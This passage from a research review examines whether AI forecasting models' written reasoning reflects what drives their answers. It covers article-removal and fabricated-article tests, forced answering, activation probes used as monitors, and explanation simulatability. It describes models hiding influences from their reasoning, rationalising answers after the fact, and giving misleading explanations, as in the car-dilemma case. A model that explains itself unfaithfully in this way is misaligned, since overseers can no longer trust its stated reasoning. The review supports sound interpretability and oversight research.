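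The removal test used 354 questions with at least one article. For each question, the researchers made a set of prompts with one article missing from each, which gave 1,303 pairs of an original prompt and a shortened one. The model answered every prompt three times. The change in the forecast was the difference between two averages:

change in forecast = | mean probability with the article − mean probability without it |

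Measuring the change in the reasoning is harder, because the model writes a different text each time even if the prompt stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues scored the similarity of two texts by averaging a measure of shared words with a measure of matching character sequences. They then calculated

change in text = (similarity among the original texts) − (similarity between original and shortened-prompt texts).

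Suppose the three original texts have an average similarity of 0.42 to one another and 0.36 to the texts written without the article. The change is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06, so removing the article altered the text more than rerunning the prompt did. A value of zero or below means that removing the article altered the text no more than rerunning the prompt did.

If the written reasoning reflected what drove the forecast, large changes in one should accompany large changes in the other. The rank correlation between the sizes of the two changes was only 0.215, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. Sarfati and colleagues call this "stealth influence".

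### How much of the silence could be chance

Three answers per prompt are too few to measure a 5-point shift reliably. If the probabilities from repeated runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of three has a standard deviation of

σ√(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82σ.

With σ at 6.6 percentage points, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.4 points. If the differences are normally distributed, 35% of them would exceed 5 points in either direction even if no article had any effect. The experiment found 460 such shifts in 1,303 pairs, which is also 35%. Sarfati and colleagues say they aimed to compare the shifts with ordinary variation, but they report neither σ nor the result. With 30 answers per prompt and the same σ, chance would produce a shift of more than 5 points only about 0.3% of the time.

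Chance shifts would also tend to look like hidden influence. Suppose that in 214 of the 460 pairs, the forecast moved only because of sampling. The text scores for those pairs would scatter around zero, and the half or so that fell below it would produce about 107 "stealth" cases with no hidden influence. The true number of chance shifts is unknown, so the 23% may be right, but the published figures don't rule out this explanation. The output of a probe of the model's internal activations also shifted in the 107 reported cases.

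Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning. "The minister has confirmed the visit" and "The minister has not confirmed the visit" share five of their six distinct words, a word overlap of 0.83. "The trip is official, according to the government" means much the same as the first sentence, but its overlap with it is only 0.09. The score could therefore stay high when a model reverses its main argument and fall sharply when it only rewords that argument.

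The similarity score can also make the model look more faithful than it is. If the original reasoning summarises five articles, removing one will delete its summary and change the text. The case would not count as stealth influence, even if the model had described that article as unimportant and the forecast depended on it. The researchers recorded whether each text cited the removed article, which would be a more direct check, but they based the 23% figure on similarity.

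Another problem is that the probability refers to whichever answer the model gives. One question in the dataset is where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear in court. Suppose the model answered "Westminster Magistrates' Court" at 60% with an article and "the Old Bailey" at 60% without it. The article would have changed the answer, but the measured change in probability would be zero. Such cases would be missing from the 460.

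When removing evidence causes a real shift in the forecast but the written reasoning stays the same, the reasoning may be leaving out only a small influence. If three articles report the same event, removing one could make the model slightly less confident without changing any of its arguments. Omitting this effect matters because several articles are not necessarily independent evidence, but it is less serious than omitting a decisive report.

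### Adding a fabricated article

In the second test, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the prompt for each of 489 questions. The forecaster again answered three times, and a Claude Sonnet judge decided whether each text cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected what the article reported.

| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
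|---|---|---|
| Forecast adopted it | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resisted it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model was easy to mislead, but its written reasoning usually mentioned the false report. It adopted the report on 409 questions and failed to mention it on only 12 of them. Sarfati and colleagues do not say how far a forecast had to move to count as adopting the report, so the row totals depend on an unstated threshold.

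For 135 of the 489 questions, the prompt contained no real articles, so it is not surprising if the model relied on the fabricated one. But even if it adopted the false report on all 135, it must also have adopted it on at least 274 of the other 354 questions (77%). Sarfati and colleagues expected the model to resist the false report more when it had more genuine evidence, but they give no figures on this.

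A question counted as "mentioned" if any of its three texts cited the article. Of the 1,227 individual texts, 46 (3.8%) omitted an article that the model had adopted. At least 36 of these come from the 12 silent questions, where all three texts omitted it. If omissions were spread at random, all three texts would omit the article on an expected 0.02 questions out of 409. Something about those 12 questions must have made omission likely, and sampling more texts would probably not have produced a mention. The article may have affected the forecast in a way that the model does not put into words, or the judge may have repeatedly missed an indirect reference.

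The same Claude model wrote the articles and judged the reasoning, and the published results include no human check. Checking only for a mention is also a weak test, as the tests with exam questions showed. The judge in *One Fabrication Is Enough* has to decide whether a forecast's conclusion rests on the fabricated event, for example because the forecast gives the event or its consequences as a reason. This would separate a forecast based on the false report from one that only lists it as a source.

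### Why 23% and 2.5% cannot be compared

Sarfati and colleagues warn that the two rates have different denominators, and the tests differ in other ways too, so comparing the rates doesn't show that the model hides the influence of real articles about nine times as often as that of fabricated ones.

| | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| What the test counts | Pairs of a question and an article | Questions |
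| Total | 460 pairs with a shift above 5 points | All 489 questions |
| Evidence of silence | Text changed no more than by chance | None of three texts cited the article |
| Silent cases | 107 (23%) | 12 (2.5%) |

The second figure rises to 2.9% if we count only the questions on which the model adopted the false report. But a forecaster that behaved identically in both tests could get very different scores, because one test compares wording and the other looks for a citation. In the wording test, a text that cites an article in both versions of a prompt can score zero for change. The written reasoning passes the citation test if it cites the fabricated article in one of three attempts.

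The articles also differ in that a real article is one of several and may repeat what the others report, while the fabricated one is new and pushes the forecast in a particular direction. Models may also be more likely to discuss evidence that conflicts with the rest. The thirty models in Redwood's test acknowledged wrong cues more often than right ones, and a similar tendency here would make fabricated articles easier to detect in the reasoning than real ones.

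A fairer comparison would use one standard for real and fabricated articles. For each real article whose removal reliably changes the forecast, a judge could check whether the original reasoning gives that article as a reason. The judge could then apply the same test to fabricated articles that change the forecast by a similar amount when added.

### Checking the measures themselves

Even then, someone would have to check that the measure detects unfaithful reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that all current measures are proxies, because researchers usually do not know a model's underlying reasoning. The paper recommends using several measures, though they could agree because they share an error.

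A proxy for faithfulness can give a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models after predicting which would be more faithful. All the measures found a statistically significant difference, but one ranked the less faithful model higher.

Zaman and Srivastava found similar disagreement. In one test, they replaced the whole reasoning with three dots and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, more than half the explanations that failed the cue test passed one of these. Passing means that the text, or a step in it, contributed to the answer, but the text may still leave out the most important influence.

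Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) compared such measures with cases where the ground truth was known, and used their conclusion as the title, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. Sarfati and colleagues cite this paper as the source of their method, which is to change the prompt and observe the response. Changing the prompt is still a sound way to find out what affects a forecast. The paper's warning applies more to the next step, which is using similarity scores or a judge's verdicts to calculate a rate of unfaithful reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues did not test their scores on forecasts whose causes they already knew.

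Their results also come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading forecasting systems. Eternis, one of the two companies behind the study, makes the forecaster. The other, Goodfire, works on reading models' internal activations, so it has an interest in showing that written reasoning is unreliable. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs and findings.

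## Answering before reasoning: how much of the forecast is already fixed

Leaving out the written reasoning is a more drastic test than changing the news articles. If the forecast stays the same, the reasoning may have had little effect on it. Sarfati and colleagues tried this in July 2026 with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger version of the 8B model they had used in the test with articles.

### Forcing an immediate answer

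The forecaster normally writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. Sarfati and colleagues added both markers to the end of the prompt with nothing between them, followed by the marker that opens the answer, so the model had to answer at once. This technique, called forced answering, removes the written reasoning, but the model still processes the whole prompt, including any news articles, before it produces the first word of its answer.

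The researchers collected ten forced answers and ten freely reasoned ones for each question. The questions came from the test set of OpenForesight, the dataset introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, and from two sets based on Al Jazeera's reporting.

| Question set | Questions | Forced answer matches the most common reasoned answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
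|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test | 302 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | 56% | 0.78 |

The questions call for a name, a place or another short answer, so two answers seldom match by chance. A match rate of 67% may be close to the highest possible, because the reasoned answers also differ from one another. Over ten runs per question, the 8B forecaster gave its most common answer 66% of the time at the lowest randomness setting and 30% at the highest. If the 32B model varies about as much, a single reasoned answer would match the most common one no more often than the forced answer did. Some of the mismatches would then be ordinary variation, and a second batch of ten reasoned answers would have shown how many.

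Agreement was lowest on the early-2026 questions, whose prompts contained no news articles. Without articles, a model has to recall the relevant facts, and it may recall some of them only as it writes out its reasoning.

Reasoning improved accuracy slightly, by 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other two sets. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and repeated it 72% of the time. In most of these cases, the correct answer was not among the model's candidates.

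Stated confidence barely changed either. The correlations in the table compare each question's average confidence with and without reasoning, and the averages themselves were nearly equal. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that confidence is independent of reasoning, but comparing averages can miss a dependence. Suppose a model reasons its way to answer A on six runs out of ten and to answer B on the other four, and that A has a 70% chance of being correct and B a 20% chance. A calibrated model would state 70% when it chose A and 20% when it chose B, for an average of 50%. Its stated confidence before reasoning should also be 50%, because that is its chance of reaching the correct answer. The averages would match even though the confidence on each run depended heavily on the reasoning.

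*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in training. It trains a model's confidence before reasoning to match how often the model solves the problem, and its confidence afterwards to match whether that particular answer is correct. On one set of maths problems, a 7B model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best method that asks for confidence only once. A similar check on the forecaster would compare runs of the same question that ended in different answers.

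### Sorting questions by the spread of the early answer

One forced pass can show how settled the model's answer is, because the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers to each question, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The table gives three invented cases.

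| Probabilities of the candidate answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.39 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 |
| Eight answers at 12.5% each | 2.08 |

In the first case, the sum is 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.39. The researchers then divided the test questions into thirds by entropy.

| Entropy of the forced answer | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
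| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They propose that a system should answer low-entropy questions at once, reason about medium-entropy ones, and look for more evidence on high-entropy ones. The low accuracy in the last row supports looking for more evidence, as does the finding that the prompt contained the correct answer for only 5% of high-entropy questions, compared with 16% of low-entropy ones. But they did not test whether further searches would help. The claim that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third is doubtful, since it added 4 points in the high-entropy third too. Each third has only about 100 questions, so the difference between a gain of 2 points and one of 4 could easily be chance. The three gains also average 3.3 points, while the gain reported for the same test set is 1.9, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

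The researchers also trained a simple classifier to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, based on the entropy, the probability of the leading answer, that answer's lead over the next, and the number of different answers. The classifier cut generated tokens by 30–47%, depending on the question set, and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because reasoning on every test question gains only 1.9 points of accuracy, so skipping it on a random 40% of them should lose only about 0.8. The classifier did better than random skipping and a rule based on stated confidence. But a reasoned answer takes 50 to 70 times as much computing power as a forced one, so somebody short of computing power might prefer to skip reasoning entirely and accept the loss of 1.9 points.

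### What a probe reads

Forced answering still relies on what the model writes. A probe works from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token on the way to the output. Researchers train this small classifier on the activations and leave the model itself unchanged. In a simple probe,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · *a* + *b*.

Here *a* is a summary of the activations in one layer, such as their average over all tokens so far. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* predicts what the researchers want to know.

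Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the 8B forecaster's answer would be correct. They tried three ways of summarising the activations, in each of 36 layers and at seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end. They chose a probe that uses layer 21 activations from late in the reasoning, summarised by how they vary together across tokens.

They compared its calibration error and AUROC with those of the model's stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also includes two general models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, that the researchers did not train to forecast.

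| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

On the 8B forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were correct 44% of the time.

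The researchers appear to have picked this probe partly for its results on the test questions, which would make it look somewhat better than it is. But it also had the lower calibration error on two sets of questions from other news sources, at 0.064 against 0.089 for sports questions and 0.140 against 0.178 for questions from Al Jazeera.

### Whether rescaling would do as much

Rescaling the stated confidence might have worked as well as the probe for the 8B forecaster. Rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps forecasts in the same order, but the probe had no advantage in AUROC. A developer could report 70% whenever the model states 93%, and 44% whenever it states 75%. Platt scaling may be too rigid for this. A fit to those two points would also turn 30% into 16%, although forecasts in that range needed little correction. Isotonic regression would avoid the problem because it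 can fit any rule that preserves the order.

Sarfati and colleagues report no baseline for this model with rescaled stated confidence, so their comparison favours the probe, which learned from tens of thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison using three models and seven datasets. They found that stated confidence after isotonic regression was competitive with a simple probe on calibration error. However, they were predicting how often a model answers a question correctly over many attempts, rather than whether a single answer is right.

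In a separate test on maths problems, Sarfati and colleagues did include rescaling, with mixed results. For a Qwen model trained to state its confidence accurately, rescaling with isotonic regression gave a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. For the same model without that training, the probe did much better on both measures.

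The case for probes is also stronger with the GLM models, where the probe had the higher AUROC. Some of that lead could come from the probe reading an answer or probability that the model had already drafted in its reasoning. When the researchers removed reasoning that contained a probability for GLM-4.5-Air, the probe still led by 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149), which rescaling could not have produced. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of the 2,960 answers were usable after a similar check for drafted answers, and the lead of 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111) could be due to chance.

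On the 8B forecaster, probes that read only as far as the end of the prompt already separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues see this as consistent with a forecast that is largely fixed before reasoning begins. The result is weak evidence for that, because a probe can separate the answers partly by recognising which questions are easy or hard, and that can be clear before the model has settled on any answer.

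### Probes as a check on the written reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check the 8B forecaster's explanations, because a probe gives a reading even when the text leaves something out. They compared the probe's readings before and after they removed a real article or inserted a fabricated one. Across 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the shifts in the probe's reading and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two shifted in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 removals where the forecast moved but the text changed no more than it would by chance, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time.

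The researchers call the probe a "lie detector" and contrast its correlation of 0.565 with the 0.215 they found for the written reasoning. The two figures are not comparable, because the written reasoning was tested only on removals, while the probe's figure also includes insertions. If the fabricated articles moved both the probe and the forecast more than removals did, combining the two tests would raise the correlation even if the probe and the forecast were unrelated within each test.

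The probe may also be picking up a forecast already written in the reasoning. Models often write a provisional probability as they reason, and the check on GLM-4.5-Air excluded 1,213 of 2,960 answers because they did. Sarfati and colleagues report no such check for the test with articles. If the reasoning contains "about 60%" with an article and "about 45%" without it, the probe's output could fall along with the final forecast just because the probe picks up those written numbers.

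Reasoning that doesn't state a number can still contain traces of the one to come. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces a confidence rating. They took activations from the position just after the answer on a high-confidence question and put them in the same position on a low-confidence one. The stated confidence rose, and it fell when they did the reverse. The model had therefore stored something like its rating before it had to state one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an earlier trace in the same model. Activations just before a multiple-choice answer explained 39% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated. Since stated confidence helps to predict correctness, a probe trained on correctness will tend to use such traces.

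Kumaran and colleagues also found positions where a probe could decode the confidence but altering the activations did not change the rating. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

So the probe adds less to an audit than the name "lie detector" implies. Running the forecaster with and without an article already shows whether the stated probability changes. If the probe's reading changes too, the article still may not be the cause, because both would also change if the reasoning happened to differ between runs. A reading taken at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning starts, would be better evidence. Activations there are the same every time the same prompt is run, so any difference must come from the change in the prompt.

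### Early answers in other tasks

Researchers have found early answers in many other models, and *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats their existence as established. How early they appear depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through their reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. Some of these researchers also worked on the forecasting study.

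On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On the harder science questions of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

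Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that the probe can already predict with high confidence. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed over 90%. But on a question about Python, the probe's leading answer changed at about the point where the model wrote that two versions of the language differed.

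Backtracking and similar changes of course were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in other responses). This suggests that these changes usually reflect real uncertainty. But neither the text nor the probe consistently changed first.

When a probe assigns 90% to an answer, that is the estimated chance that the model will end up choosing it, not the model's confidence that it is right. The probability could be high because the model starts out leaning toward that answer, then checks it through reasoning and nearly always confirms it. The reasoning would look performative by this measure even if the check could have changed the answer.

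As on the MMLU questions, the immediate answer in forecasting is usually the final one, but probably for a different reason. The models could recall most of the MMLU answers. The 32B forecaster was right on only about a third of its test questions, and further reasoning cannot reveal an event if neither the prompt nor the weights contain any sign of it.

### When unneeded reasoning still affects the answer

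If a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, this suggests that it didn't need the reasoning. But the reasoning may still have influenced the answer when the model wrote it out. Similarly, a person may remember that 12 × 12 is 144 and still work it out on paper, and if they make a mistake and get 134, they may report that instead.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found this pattern in five small models on four kinds of yes/no question. Probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with an argument for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms.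 Written reasoning had improved accuracy least on that task, so the models were following reasoning they did not need to answer the questions.

An early answer can also influence the text that follows. Cox and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. This often changed the final answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The push continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have partly changed those answers directly rather than through the preceding text. The method also had little success with the one reasoning model the researchers tried.

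Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same with reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. They changed the models' decisions in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

In the forecasting experiment, the forecaster's reasoning also had a measurable effect, raising the probability of the leading candidate on about two-thirds of the test questions. Such a change would matter a great deal on a yes/no question, where the forecast is the probability itself and a model can answer "Yes" at 55% or at 95%. The match rates for short answers are therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning changes a yes/no forecast.

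Resampling measures the effect of the text more directly. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out that forced answering can miss the importance of an early sentence. A plan may lead to the right answer only through a much later calculation, so an answer forced straight after the plan will still be wrong. They instead had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers when the sentence was kept with those when a sentence with a different meaning replaced it. On maths problems, the most important steps were calculations when measured by forced answering, but planning and backtracking when measured by resampling.

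In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to exam questions with a misleading hint. They selected 40 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. In other tests, inserted sentences that the model had not written changed its decisions much less than sentences it had generated at that point. Experiments that insert outside text can therefore understate how much a model's own reasoning affects its decisions. For a forecast, researchers could resample from the sentence where the model chooses a base rate and check whether the final probability changes with it.

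A model can also commit to a forecast early and still explain it faithfully. In the invented central bank example, the model might settle on 85% as soon as it has processed the market price. If it then wrote that it had stayed close to the market, that sentence would be faithful even though it played no part in producing the forecast. Forced answering tests when a forecast forms, and the explanation can be true or false whether that happens early or late.

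The timing may also differ for systems that search while they reason. The 32B forecaster had all its evidence in the prompt before it began, whereas a search agent's evidence depends partly on what it looks up. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus forecast each of 200 questions eight times, and on 38% of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. But the average standard deviation was only 8 percentage points, so many of these forecasts probably crossed 50% by a small margin.

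## Do a model's explanations help predict what it will do?

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If a model writes that it suspects heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, a reader would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and can check by asking the model about such a patient. An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. By this standard, stated reasoning does better than one might expect from the tests with planted cues and missing articles.

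### Predicting a model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its seven datasets cover health, business and ethics, but not forecasting. Some questions require a prediction, such as whether an employee will soon leave a company, but the model only chooses between two answers based on a short profile. It is given no news or deadline and doesn't give a probability.

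The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a related case that differs in a few details. For six of the datasets, this is a real record that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the medically impossible patients that software can create when it edits a description at random. A second language model, the predictor, then uses the original case and the first model's answer to predict how the first model will answer the new case. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

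Mayne and colleagues collected 1,000 such pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and averaged the results of five predictors. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A* with explanation − *A* without explanation) / (1 − *A* without explanation).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without the explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations added 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 9.55/27.50 = 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG would mean they made predictions worse.

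| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, between 11.0% and 36.5%. The smallest models tended to score lowest, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored highest. Having models reason for longer made little difference.

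Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, so even a perfect explanation could not bring the NSG to 100%. An observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' explanations, observers reached 35.6% and 34.9%, less than half of those maximums.

The researchers varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer. The test therefore measures what a reader can learn from an explanation, whether or not the explanation helped produce the answer, so a model that settles on its answer before explaining it could still score well.

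The short explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped the predictors more than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. Young found that models acknowledged planted cues much less often in their final answers than in their full reasoning. Short explanations may therefore be more useful than raw reasoning for learning a model's usual criteria, but less useful for detecting an unusual influence.

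### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer didn't know how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
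| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.) A model's own explanations worked better in every model family, and none of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also had a small advantage.

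Substitute explanations from other models produced 88–95% as much gain as the models' own explanations. Models trained on similar text may give age or blood pressure similar weight, so another model's explanation could be accurate by coincidence. Alternatively, a general account of what matters in heart disease may be enough to improve the predictions. In either case, only 2 to 4 points of the gain are evidence that a model's explanations describe that model in particular.

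### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "egregiously" unfaithful if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list rates, this happened in 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B) of cases. These figures probably overstate how often explanations mislead. The definition in the paper's appendix does not require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of the cases may simply have been hard to predict.

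In one case, the model's explanation does look misleading. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The stated principle explains only the first answer, while a preference for saving women would explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

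The NSG also varied widely between subjects, averaging 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%. The income questions gave little evidence that models had learned in training to avoid stating certain reasons. Changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

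### Applying the test to a forecast

The same method would work for forecasts. In an invented example, a model gives a 47% chance that a parliament will pass a bill within six months. Its explanation is that about 10% of comparable bills still under debate pass each month, which implies 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. An experimenter then shortens the deadline to three months and asks an observer to predict the model's new forecast.

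An observer who has seen only the first forecast might guess 35%, while one who has also read the explanation can calculate 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. If the model's second forecast is 28%, the explanation has reduced the observer's error from 7 percentage points to 1. If it is 45%, the explanation has increased the error from 10 points to 18, and the stated base rate was a poor guide to how the model treats deadlines.

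The NSG formula needs only a small change for this purpose. It is equivalent to

NSG = 1 − (error with explanation) / (error without explanation),

where the error is the share of wrong predictions. For forecasts, the error can be the average distance between the observer's prediction and the model's new probability. The experimenter would need many questions, and several runs of each, because a model's forecast can move by a few points with no change in the prompt.

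The result would depend heavily on which changes the experimenter chose. Moving the deadline tests a reason the model gave, but finding a reason it left out requires changing something the explanation does not mention. In the invented central bank example, the model attributed its 85% forecast to falling inflation and rising unemployment, but its answer dropped to 41% when the market price fell to 40%. An observer who trusted the explanation would have predicted 85% again and been wrong by 44 points. Someone who had not read it might have guessed 60% from the lower price and been wrong by 19 points.

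If inflation and the market price had changed together, as they often do in real data, the same explanation could have appeared to predict the model's forecasts well. A high NSG is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if the test includes cases where the stated reason and other likely reasons would lead to different forecasts.

### Grading explanations for quality

Forecasting benchmarks more often assess explanations by having a judge grade them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news and market prices. Claude Sonnet 4 grades each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how well it selects sources, how well it extracts evidence from them, how it combines and weighs that evidence, whether the final probability follows from the reasoning,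 and whether it recognises uncertainty and counterarguments.

| Criterion | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 3.69 | 3.57 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 2.97 |
| Evidence | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 2.88 |
| Weighing | 4.14 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 2.93 | 2.29 |
| Link to forecast | 3.97 | 3.67 | 3.48 | 3.39 | 2.37 |
| Uncertainty | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.66 | 3.75 | 2.87 |
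| Average | 3.88 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 2.68 |

The grades roughly follow accuracy. GPT-5 also had the best Brier score of these five models, and Llama 4 Scout had the worst. People who graded 170 of the explanations differed from Claude by an average of 0.42 points. This small difference is limited evidence of agreement, because two raters who mostly give threes and fours will rarely be far apart, even if they disagree about which explanations are better.

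More importantly, neither the people nor Claude could see what had produced the forecast. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave Madrid a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o lowered this to 70%, citing Madrid's missing players and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same articles and mentioned the same problems but raised the figure to 79%, citing the loss of Al Hilal's top scorer. Either explanation could earn a good grade, but both models could have chosen their number first and then found reasons for it.

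The way Prophet Arena obtained these explanations also makes this a real possibility. The models wrote them in response to a special prompt asking for structured reasoning. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it changed Brier scores by less than 0.02 for each of 12 models, improving some and worsening others. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly produces a "structured summary" and does not improve the forecasts. A judge who has only the summary cannot tell whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its forecast.

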